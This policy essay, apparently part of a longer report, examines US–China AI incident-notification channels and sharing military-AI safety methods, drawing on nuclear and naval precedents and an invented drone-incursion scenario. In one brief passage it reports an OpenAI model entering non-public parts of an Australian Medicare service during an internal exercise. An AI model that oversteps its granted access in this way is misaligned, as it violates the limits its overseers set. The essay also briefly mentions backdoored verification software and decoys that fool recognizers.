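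These gaps were partly deliberate. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short and the two sides had left the specifics for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists what the two sides still had to settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what follows if a government fails to report. It suggests starting with a common scale of risks, since the two sides cannot agree on when to send an alert if they disagree about what a major risk is.

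Staffing may be as hard to settle as thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a body that can test models and also has security authority, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. The person who understands an incident, such as an engineer, may not be the diplomat who has the authority to call Beijing.

### Military systems and the November dialogue

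Neither text includes or excludes military systems. The plain meaning of "AI incidents" would cover a drone whose navigation software fails. But the talks began among trade officials, and Bessent's description fits the models of companies such as OpenAI better than it fits weapons. EconoTimes mentions one such incident, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The Chinese text separately lists an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

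The channel therefore probably exists mainly for civilian models, and nobody outside the two governments can be sure that an alert about a military drone would go through it. This uncertainty is dangerous because, after an accident, civilian officials might assume that the military had called, while officers might assume that anything involving AI was the civilians' responsibility. A sentence in the military memorandum stating whether it covers accidents caused by software would remove the doubt.

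It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share testing methods and create the alert channel at a coming dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. China's summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for closer communication on the safety risks of AI but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

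The Shenzhen meeting produced a statement about military AI, but only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same interview he limited this to "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That limit would exclude most strikes in a war, which are not major operations. The Chinese summary contains only Xi's general remark that AI should always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Even if both sides confirmed it, the pledge would cover only who makes decisions and would not require either government to report an accident.

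### Nuclear alarms and encounters at sea

An agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 is a closer precedent for the new channel than the Cold War hotline, to which the press has compared it. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applied if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each side also had to announce test launches in advance if the missiles would leave its territory in the other's direction.

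The first article of the 1971 agreement required each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental use, but only "as it deems necessary". The duty to notify the other side was therefore stricter than the duty to make weapons safer. The reverse is true for military AI, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons but not to report to anyone.

No notice of a possible detonation under the agreement is publicly known, perhaps because no accident met the threshold. False alarms are a better test of whether states warn each other. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack. Washington did not tell Moscow, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after newspapers reported the alarm. Moscow apparently did no better in 1983, since the false alarm that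 Stanislav Petrov caught became public only in the 1990s. The United States had a legal defence in 1979, because its sensors had detected no unidentified objects and the error was in the computers. In many AI failures, too, the sensor works but the software misreads its data, so a new agreement would have to cover false outputs as well as unidentified objects.

Routine notices have worked better. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union expanded their duty to announce missile launches and sent the notices through centres with permanent staff. When Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to announce launches. Announcing a planned test is much easier than reporting an accident because the state doesn't have to admit a mistake.

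The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules for encounters between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing one another. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. The navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985 because serious incidents had become rarer. The navies also kept talking after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

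This success probably owed much to the annual meetings, where officers with experience at sea discussed particular incidents with little publicity. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because both crews could see that a destroyer had cut across another ship's bow, whereas a software fault is invisible from outside. Agreeing on rules of behaviour also does not guarantee that states will follow them. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

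### Reactor accidents and software flaws

The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments responded within five months with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A party must "forthwith" notify states that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and tell them its time, place and nature. It must then supply data that help them protect their people, such as the assumed cause, the weather and the measures taken. Each party also names a contact point available at all hours.

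The duty applies only if radioactive material crosses a border, or may do so, in an amount that could matter for safety in another state. It covers any reactor "wherever located", which would include one on a warship, but it does not cover nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The five recognized nuclear powers said at the time that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons as well. The negotiators thus left the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary, as the US–Chinese texts may have done for military AI.

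States have mostly followed the rules after civilian nuclear accidents. Japan was in contact with the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But no government has accepted responsibility for a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that spread over Europe in 2017, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. In 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed at least five nuclear specialists, in what American officials described as an accident with a nuclear-powered missile. Russia released little information, and several Russian stations in the global network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. Other countries can detect radioactivity even when the government responsible stays silent. A fault in a targeting system leaves no such trace, so a duty to report AI accidents would depend more on governments being honest.

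The UN cyber norm on reporting vulnerabilities applies directly to software. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. Under one of these, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, so the norm covers warnings given before any accident happens. Once the manufacturer releases a fix, users everywhere can install it.

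States have followed the norm of reporting software flaws selectively, because their intelligence services exploit them. The US National Security Agency reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft in early 2020. But it had reportedly exploited an earlier Windows flaw for years before thieves published its tools. The WannaCry attack of 2017 then used that flaw to disable computers in British hospitals. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services benefit. Military AI would create the same conflict between reporting flaws and exploiting them, since a flaw in a widely used vision model might let an army hide its tanks from several enemies at once.

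These precedents suggest that states report most reliably when the event is easy to recognize, the report reveals little, and someone has the job of receiving the report. An incident involving a misbehaving weapon may meet none of these conditions unless governments prepare for it.

### An invented alert

Suppose country A patrols its border with country B using small armed drones. The drones are allowed to follow suspicious vehicles but must stay at least five kilometres inside A. At 2:10 a.m. one follows a truck past this limit and flies into B.

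A's operator supervises 12 drones and notices the problem at 2:14. B's radar has already detected the drone, so B knows of the danger before any message can arrive. To detect such a failure early, A needs an alarm that does not depend on the drone's own software, such as one based on a separate tracker. If the drone has miscalculated its position, it will keep reporting that it is inside A even though the tracker shows it is not.

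The operator can see what the drone is doing but not why. A software update installed the day before may have weakened the rule about the border. Someone in B may have sent false satellite signals to misdirect the drone, or an officer may have entered the limit incorrectly. Engineers may need days to find the cause, and they may need to examine the drone itself. A should therefore report the event before it knows the cause, and follow up with an attribution when it does.

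In March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three officers for not following procedures. If India had reported the accident earlier without committing to a cause, Pakistan would have had the information it needed sooner, and India would not have had to change its explanation. The two countries' existing agreements on reporting accidents with nuclear weapons and announcing ballistic missile tests did not cover this accident.

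Deciding whether to notify can take longer than everything else. A's duty officer asks a general, who asks the ministry, which asks the head of government's office. Each has reasons to hesitate, including embarrassment and the fear of exposing a weakness. If four levels take ten minutes each, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 67 kilometres in the meantime. A can avoid this delay by letting the duty officer send a first message from an approved template and leaving later messages to senior officials.

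| Part of the message | What A sends | What A can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An armed drone left its patrol area at 2:10 and entered B without authorization | What it was looking for |
| Position | Last known place, height, speed and direction | How A tracks it |
| Danger | It carries two small missiles, and A cannot rule out that it will fire | How the missiles find their targets |
| Cause | Unknown; A is examining the software and possible interference | The suspected flaw |
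| Action | A has ordered the drone to return and grounded others of its type | How the recall signal works |
| Request | B should keep people away from the area and may shoot the drone down; A will call again at 2:45 | Nothing |

Such a message would reveal little, even to an enemy. B already knows from its radar that the drone is there, and most of what would help B defeat the drones is in the right-hand column.

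B must then decide whether to believe it. Suppose that B's commander initially sees a 30% chance that A sent the drone on purpose. She expects A to send a message after 80% of accidents, but also to use one as a cover story in 40% of deliberate incursions. By Bayes' rule, the message reduces the chance that the incursion was deliberate to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If A says nothing, the corresponding figure is

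(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

An apology that A could send just as easily after a deliberate incursion would thus help only a little. It would help more if A gave the drone's exact position and permission to shoot it down, because a state on a secret mission would rarely offer these. If, to use invented numbers, the commander expects such an offer in only 5% of deliberate incursions but still in 80% of accidents, the chance that A acted on purpose falls below 3%. The example also shows a drawback of having a channel, which is that B will find silence more suspicious once it expects to hear about accidents.

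The follow-up begins with the call at 2:45, which A should make even if it has nothing new to report. B may have shot the drone down by then, in which case it will want to examine the drone before returning it. A few weeks later, A should tell B what it found and what it has changed. Sharing anything more, such as the method it used to find the fault, would be a transfer of safety technology rather than a notification. B can contribute radar tracks, which may help A's engineers reconstruct the flight. If the drone has killed someone in a border village, A should also publish an account of the accident.

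### Where an alert can fail

A late alert may be worse than useless if the recipient has already retaliated and takes the message for an excuse. This is more likely if B's air defences fire automatically, because they may destroy the drone within seconds, long before the duty officer finds the notification template. Notification cannot stop that first exchange, but it can still prevent B's leaders from deciding to attack the base from which the drone came.

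Alerts also get lost inside the receiving government. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket off Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin reportedly opened the case that holds the nuclear launch controls. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Sometimes a government does not take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

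A false alert can be a mistake or a forgery. A's monitoring software might report that a drone has strayed when it hasn't. A third party might forge a message to persuade B to hold its fire during a real attack, so B needs a way to call back and check who sent it. A real alert can also mislead if it is sent on the wrong form. When a Slovenian nuclear plant had a coolant leak in 2008, the authorities first alerted neighbouring countries on a form meant for exercises.

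If the threshold for reporting were low and A sent 50 urgent alerts a year, only one of which concerned a real danger, B's staff would soon stop treating them as urgent. A very high threshold would leave out minor failures that both sides could learn from. The two governments could reserve immediate alerts for weapons that cross a border, fire without authorization or cannot be recalled, and discuss less serious failures at a regular meeting, as the navies did after 1972.

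EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and how to respond. He fears one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy contains the same warning about cyber incidents involving AI, so experts in both countries recognize the danger.

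### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Notification is one of several confidence-building measures. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew up an influential list for military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Their most ambitious idea was an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the one from 1972. They also suggested that states:

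- publish how they test military AI, and discuss safety in official and unofficial talks;
- mark autonomous vehicles so that others know no person is aboard;
- keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas;
- keep humans in control of nuclear launches and put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

Unlike its model, an agreement on autonomous incidents would require the parties to settle in advance how their uncrewed boats react when another vessel comes close, ignores a signal or fires a warning shot. A captain can apply a new rule with common sense, but an uncrewed boat will do only what its software makes it do. Publishing the boats' reactions would make them more predictable, but a hostile navy could then provoke them safely up to the point at which they fire. A state might publish the general rule, such as "keep 500 metres away", without revealing when its boats use force.

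Marks and exclusion zones are easier to observe than software. A state can see a light on another state's drone, or notice that the drone has entered a forbidden area, even if it can't tell why. But a state could put the light for "remotely controlled" on a drone that chooses its own targets, and nobody could detect the lie by looking. An exclusion zone is more reliable because the observing state needs to know only where the drone is. It is also a useful threshold for notification, since any crossing would trigger a message, whatever the cause.

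Later authors have paid more attention to the companies that build the models. In 2023 Sarah Shoker, then at OpenAI, Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures. The measures included crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports, as well as technical measures such as documentation of a model's limits, labels on AI-generated content, joint attempts to break models, and shared evaluations. Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research started from the risks, distinguishing failures in the technology from wider dangers such as escalation and proliferation, so that states could match each measure to a danger. Her approach helps show that a notification may stop a software fault from turning into a crisis but will not keep the software from spreading.

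Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments begin with a short list of narrowly defined risks that they can treat as technical problems. Each side would share its tools for dealing with them. The governments would postpone disputes about export controls and limits on releasing models, or discuss them elsewhere. This seems sensible for a first meeting, though a list confined to civilian models would postpone the military cases in which a misunderstanding could do the most harm.

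### Unofficial talks between experts

American and Chinese experts have discussed these problems for longer than their governments have. These unofficial talks, known as "track II", often include former officials and retired officers. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security that continued while relations between the two governments worsened. He and his host, Ryan Hass of Brookings, discuss the value of keeping such talks going despite competition.

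The experts have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Translation can hide a disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security". In English, a safety incident suggests an accident and a security incident suggests an attack, and B's commander has to tell the two apart at 2:15 a.m. A mistranslated alert could make her more suspicious. Definitions of "loss of control" and "human involvement" matter for the same reason, because a government that counts a drone as controlled whenever someone could recall it will report fewer incidents than one that requires a person to approve each attack.

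Experts cannot commit their governments, and a glossary does not specify when an officer should send a message. But experts can try things that officials would find embarrassing. In a joint exercise, an American and a Chinese team could work through the drone incident, write each other alerts, and compare what each thought the other meant. They could use invented drones and faults, so neither side would have to reveal anything about its own.

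## Giving safety methods to a rival

Notifying a rival that a weapon has gone wrong does not make the next failure less likely. For that, the rival needs a safety method, such as a better way to test its software or a device that keeps a drone from firing without orders. States seldom give such methods to a rival. The best-known exception is the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have these locks, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile on his own initiative could have started a war that neither government intended.

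### How the locks work

Late in 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than a single American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was on the tour, became an early advocate of putting locks on the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered the weapons of American as well as allied forces, so it also guarded against unauthorized use by American officers.

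The first locks blocked a circuit needed to arm the weapon. A crew could close the circuit only by entering a short numerical code, which higher command would release with the order to use the weapon. Anyone who has used a combination lock can understand the idea. Later models sat deep inside the warhead, took longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Engineers cannot fit such a lock without knowing the warhead's layout, and a rival who learns how the lock resists tampering may also learn how to defeat it.

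A state can have a safety mechanism without using it. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later said that the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of American Minuteman missiles had consisted of eight zeros. The US Air Force has disputed this.

The United States could tell the Soviet Union about the first locks on its nuclear weapons without revealing how the warheads worked. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. The Soviet Union later fitted blocking devices to its own weapons, although it is hard to tell how much the speech influenced that decision.

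### Ding's four cases

The United States treated some nuclear powers differently. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

| Case | Technology | Did the United States share it? | Relations between the governments | Contact between weapons scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Yes | Crises over Berlin and Cuba | Slight |
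| China, 1990–1999 | Complex devices | No | Strained after 1989, then warmer, then a spying scandal | New and closely supervised |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | No | Sanctions, then partnership after September 2001 | Almost none |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods | Yes | Mostly cooperative | Regular from 1992 |

In Ding's explanation, a rival can build a simple safety device once it knows the concept. Once Soviet engineers knew that the US had put a coded lock on its bombs, they could design their own without meeting the Americans. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, so the engineers have to meet, and its details involve secret warhead designs. The engineers on each side must therefore judge which questions they can safely answer and trust their counterparts not to use the meetings for spying. Ding concludes that sharing complex safety technology requires engineers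 who already trust each other.

The Russian case shows how such trust can develop. In 1992, when Russia's weapons laboratories were short of money and Washington feared for the security of their warheads and nuclear materials, the directors of the American and Russian laboratories exchanged visits. Their scientists began with basic physics. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recommended the same sequence for China. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that joint research is always the best place to start building trust.

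Experts can also help without handing over a design. In a technique known as negative guidance, the recipient describes its own plan and the adviser says only where it is going wrong. American scientists advised French weapons designers this way in the 1970s because American law restricted what they could share directly, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. The technique protects the adviser's secrets better than the recipient's, since the recipient has to describe its work first. France could accept that because the United States was an ally, but a rival might not.

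Negative guidance reveals more than it seems to. If 16 designs look possible and each answer rules out half of those that remain, four answers identify the right one. The help is also not limited to safety, since the French reportedly used the advice to improve their missiles and warheads.

### Politics, law and hidden switches

Political risk could explain some of the same cases, and Hecker's account of China gives it a large role. In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts asked for help with PALs. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it. In 1994 Hecker proposed exchanges that would include weapon safety, in which Chinese scientists had expressed particular interest. The State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and officials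 from six government bodies supervised it.

In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When the two sides tried to resume contact a few years later, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial, and the weapons laboratories never revived their programme.

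Hecker has a stake in the matter because the Cox Report damaged the laboratory he had led, but his view that the reaction went too far has independent support. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah accepted that China had obtained classified information through espionage, yet urged the government to weigh the safety value of scientific contacts before ending them.

The Soviet case is hard to explain by politics alone, because relations were far worse in 1962 than in 1994. However, a speech in Michigan did the Kennedy administration little political harm, whereas years of visits between weapons laboratories gave opponents in Congress plenty to attack. Complexity may therefore matter partly because it makes cooperation take longer and attract more attention. Hecker's plan for China also fits Ding's theory, since he hoped that work on safeguards would create enough trust for the scientists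 to move on to weapon safety. The contacts ended for political reasons before this could be tested.

Complexity alone cannot account for Agnew's failure in 1982, because the basic lock was no harder to explain then than it had been 20 years earlier. Perhaps the basic idea was already so well known that only the complex version was worth asking for. Hecker and his colleagues thought that China might have received help with PALs from Russia by 1994. If so, the American refusal achieved little.

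The officials cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to Agnew as their reason. It forbids the recognized nuclear powers to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a state without recognized status make or acquire them. The treaty recognizes states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, as China did in 1964, so the ban on helping unrecognized states did not stop the United States from giving China locks. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so the ban did pose a legal problem there. A lawyer could argue that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb, but engineers who fit a modern one may have to advise on the design of the warhead. The treaty therefore helps explain the Pakistani case much better than the Chinese one.

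The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, with items such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had not shared PALs. Pakistan had its own reason for caution, because its officials feared that a hidden switch in an American lock would let Washington disable their weapons. Sharing only the concept avoids this risk, because the recipient builds the device itself. This is another reason for Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology, and it has little to do with American secrets.

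The balance of knowledge may also matter. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met as equals. China had conducted about 45 and, as Hecker acknowledges, would have learned more than it taught. Four cases are too few to separate all these influences, especially since only one concerns a simple device. They do show that a state can share a simple safety idea despite a hostile relationship. It is plausible, though less certain, that sharing a complex one requires years of contact.

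### Safer weapons and riskier deployment

A more basic objection is that sharing a safety method may increase risk even if the method works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares such methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster and more dangerously. American officials feared that if Pakistan's government had firmer control over its nuclear weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

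The objection depends on how much more often the rival deploys its weapons once they are safer. If a rival sends out armed drones 2,000 times a year and each deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is 2 a year. A shared method that cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000 lowers the expected number to 0.5. The rival would have to quadruple its deployments, to 8,000 a year, to bring the number back to 2.

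This threshold falls if accidents become more severe. If the rival also arms its drones more heavily, so that each accident kills twice as many people, expected deaths return to their old level at 4,000 deployments.

False confidence in a method is even more dangerous. Suppose the rival's generals accept two accidents a year and deploy as many drones as that allows. If they know the true chance of an accident is 1 in 4,000, they will deploy 8,000 times and have about two accidents, as before. If they wrongly believe the method has cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, they will deploy 20,000 times and have about five. A state that shares a method should therefore also share its evidence of how well the method works, including the conditions in which it fails.

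The nuclear record does not settle the matter. The number of American warheads in Europe kept growing after Kennedy's decision and peaked at about 7,300 in 1971, but the United States was expanding its forces for other reasons too. Pakistan enlarged its arsenal without American locks and says it has developed its own code locks. But quadrupling a nuclear arsenal takes years, while a state with a drone factory and a working program might quadruple its flights in months, so the objection is stronger for cheap autonomous weapons than for the nuclear weapons that inspired it. The calculation also counts only accidents, so it leaves out people the rival kills deliberately on the additional flights.

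### Areas of AI safety in which rivals could cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such cooperation on AI in general would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to cause harm. Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks for research on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and judge verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

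Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made. If a developer names the images on which it trained a model, a verification method would show whether the claim is true. The verifier would not have to find out what else the developer knows, so verification should reveal less than an open-ended inspection. The Open Skies Treaty used the same principle, allowing states to fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

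Verification also carries security risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how the owner guards it. A state that helps to write the verification software could insert a backdoor and later use it to fake compliance. Pakistan had a similar fear that a lock for its nuclear weapons would contain a hidden switch. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software publicly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

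Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for when a model is too dangerous to use. They mostly set down what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Their main weakness is that a government may try to write the rules in its own favour.

Evaluations and infrastructure carry more risk. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to draw out its best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step makes it better at many tasks. Shared computers and software tools can serve weapons research as easily as safety research. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area, but they see less danger in work on basic questions, such as whether a test gives reliable results.

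These are expert judgements, and they cover only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of cooperating in each area to later work, so cooperation in a low-risk area would not necessarily prevent much harm.

RAND is more cautious, warning that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable. Human feedback can train a model to follow any set of values, and a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could help a developer teach it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most such insights themselves, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. It therefore considers risk-management protocols and incident reporting safer topics for Washington to discuss than technical matters. All three of China's AI regulations at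 the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn something too.

Both publications favour protocols, but they differ over verification, which is technical work and would fall outside RAND's safer option. RAND's preference makes sense for the most advanced models. Its drawback is that a protocol can require a military to test its drones in fog without teaching anyone how to do it well. RAND also admits that better management could encourage a rival to use AI more boldly, so keeping to non-technical subjects does not remove the seatbelt problem.

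### Sorting military methods

Neither publication ranks methods for making weapons safer. The table applies Ding's concern with complexity and RAND's concern with capability to some candidates.

| Method | What the states would have to exchange | Gain in fighting power |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a different type of sensor to confirm a missile alarm | A sentence | Little |
| A patrol boundary enforced by a separate tracker | A short description | Little |
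| A timer that disables a lost munition | A performance standard | Little |
| A common record of what the software recommended and what the operator did | An agreed form | Little |
| Asking an AI adviser the same question with and without a deadline | Instructions and sample scenarios | Some, because its advice may become steadier |
| Training operators to catch wrong advice | Instructors and joint exercises | Moderate, because they hit fewer wrong targets |
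| Teaching a recognizer to refer unfamiliar cases to a person | Code, data and experienced engineers | Considerable |
| Making a recognizer resistant to decoys | Examples of attacks, code and engineers | High |

States could publish the first four methods or send them to a rival without much trust between them. The timer has a precedent in the mines protocol, which covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The protocol sets these limits but lets each army design its own fuse, so a similar standard for autonomous munitions would not require states to reveal their circuit designs.

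Methods for improving recognizers are a poor choice to share with a rival, even if the engineers trust each other, because a recognizer that makes fewer mistakes is also a better weapon. Operator training is a harder case because it could greatly benefit civilians, but the instructors would have to watch the rival's soldiers at work, which neither side may want. The two militaries could practise together on a civilian task, such as finding survivors in images of a flood, and then train their own targeting staff separately.

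A simple method can still be unsafe to share. For example, a list of the paint patterns that fool a recognizer would fit on a page, but it would help a rival evade the recognizer.

The label "safety" can also mislead. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer. Hui Zhang, in a later history that Hecker cites, reports that a test carried out while Hecker was visiting the scientists' institute was meant to develop more advanced warheads. China did test a safer type of explosive in July 1996, so the scientists' claim was at least partly true. The same programme served both purposes, and a foreign partner could not easily have supported only one.

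### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In 1962 the American government owned the locks and controlled the laboratories that made them, so it could decide to discuss the locks. Private companies now lead AI development. Fujimoto and Benz take this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who add that companies may give too little weight to national interests. A government that wanted to explain a safety method to Beijing might first have to get it from a company that considers it a trade secret.

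A nuclear lock also has one use, while much AI software has many. An improvement that stops a vision model from being too confident may help a factory inspect car parts, a hospital read scans and a missile choose a target. The state that shares the improvement cannot limit it to the intended use. Unlike with the recognizers in the table, the danger here may come from a method that nobody developed for weapons.

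Software is easy to copy, which makes its spread hard to control. The Soviet Union had to build every nuclear weapon lock it wanted, but a military that receives a program can install it on 10,000 drones or pass it to an ally the same day. In the 1990s, US officials similarly feared that knowledge given to China would reach Pakistan or North Korea. Easy copying also helps harmless safety methods spread quickly, but nobody can recall a program that turns out to be more useful for fighting than its developers expected.

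The most important difference is that no single part of a military AI system does the job of the lock. A PAL prevents one well-defined event, the unauthorized use of a weapon, and it can do so because a code is either right or wrong. A coded lock would be worthwhile on a drone too, but most of the known harm from military AI has occurred in authorized attacks. In Barisha the ground commander called in the strike himself, and a code could not have shown him whether the men in the vehicle were farm workers. Preventing such errors takes good data, varied trials, trained operators and honest records, and an army can fail if it lacks any one of these.

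AI also changes faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas the state of the art in AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating. A simple rule, such as requiring a second sensor for missile alarms, can remain useful through many generations of software, but a detailed method for testing one type of model might be obsolete by the time two governments agree to exchange it.

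### Making contact early

If sharing complex safety methods requires trust, states have to start building that trust before they need it. RAND agrees, although it recommends that early meetings avoid core technical information. It attributes the Soviet success to earlier contact between experts, and the failures with China and Pakistan to the lack of such contact. This explanation fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962, when a public speech was enough to share the method.

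AI researchers have an advantage over Cold War weapons scientists because many already know their counterparts in the rival country. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers work together more often than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Americans have worked with Chinese researchers more often than with those from any other foreign country since 2017, although they write most of their papers in the field without foreign co-authors. Most of these researchers are civilians. An engineer who has published with a colleague in Beijing may be able to judge whether a proposed test makes sense, but she probably does not know the officers who would use it.

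Rivals could start sharing safety methods on a small scale, as the nuclear laboratories did. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to combine several technologies for protecting nuclear material. Chinese officials and industry managers watched, and the demonstration did not require anyone to open a warhead. A comparable event for AI could use a public image recognizer and invented vehicles. Each side would plan and run a winter trial, then explain its choices to the other. Both might learn more from the discussion than from a written protocol.

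Such contacts can have practical results. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues, they saw it as a foreign problem, and it took several visits to change their minds. American and Chinese agencies then improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a further programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, and credits long-standing relationships between the two countries' scientists for it. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stalled, but experts continue to meet. In July 2026, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, co-hosted a dialogue near Beijing at a training centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

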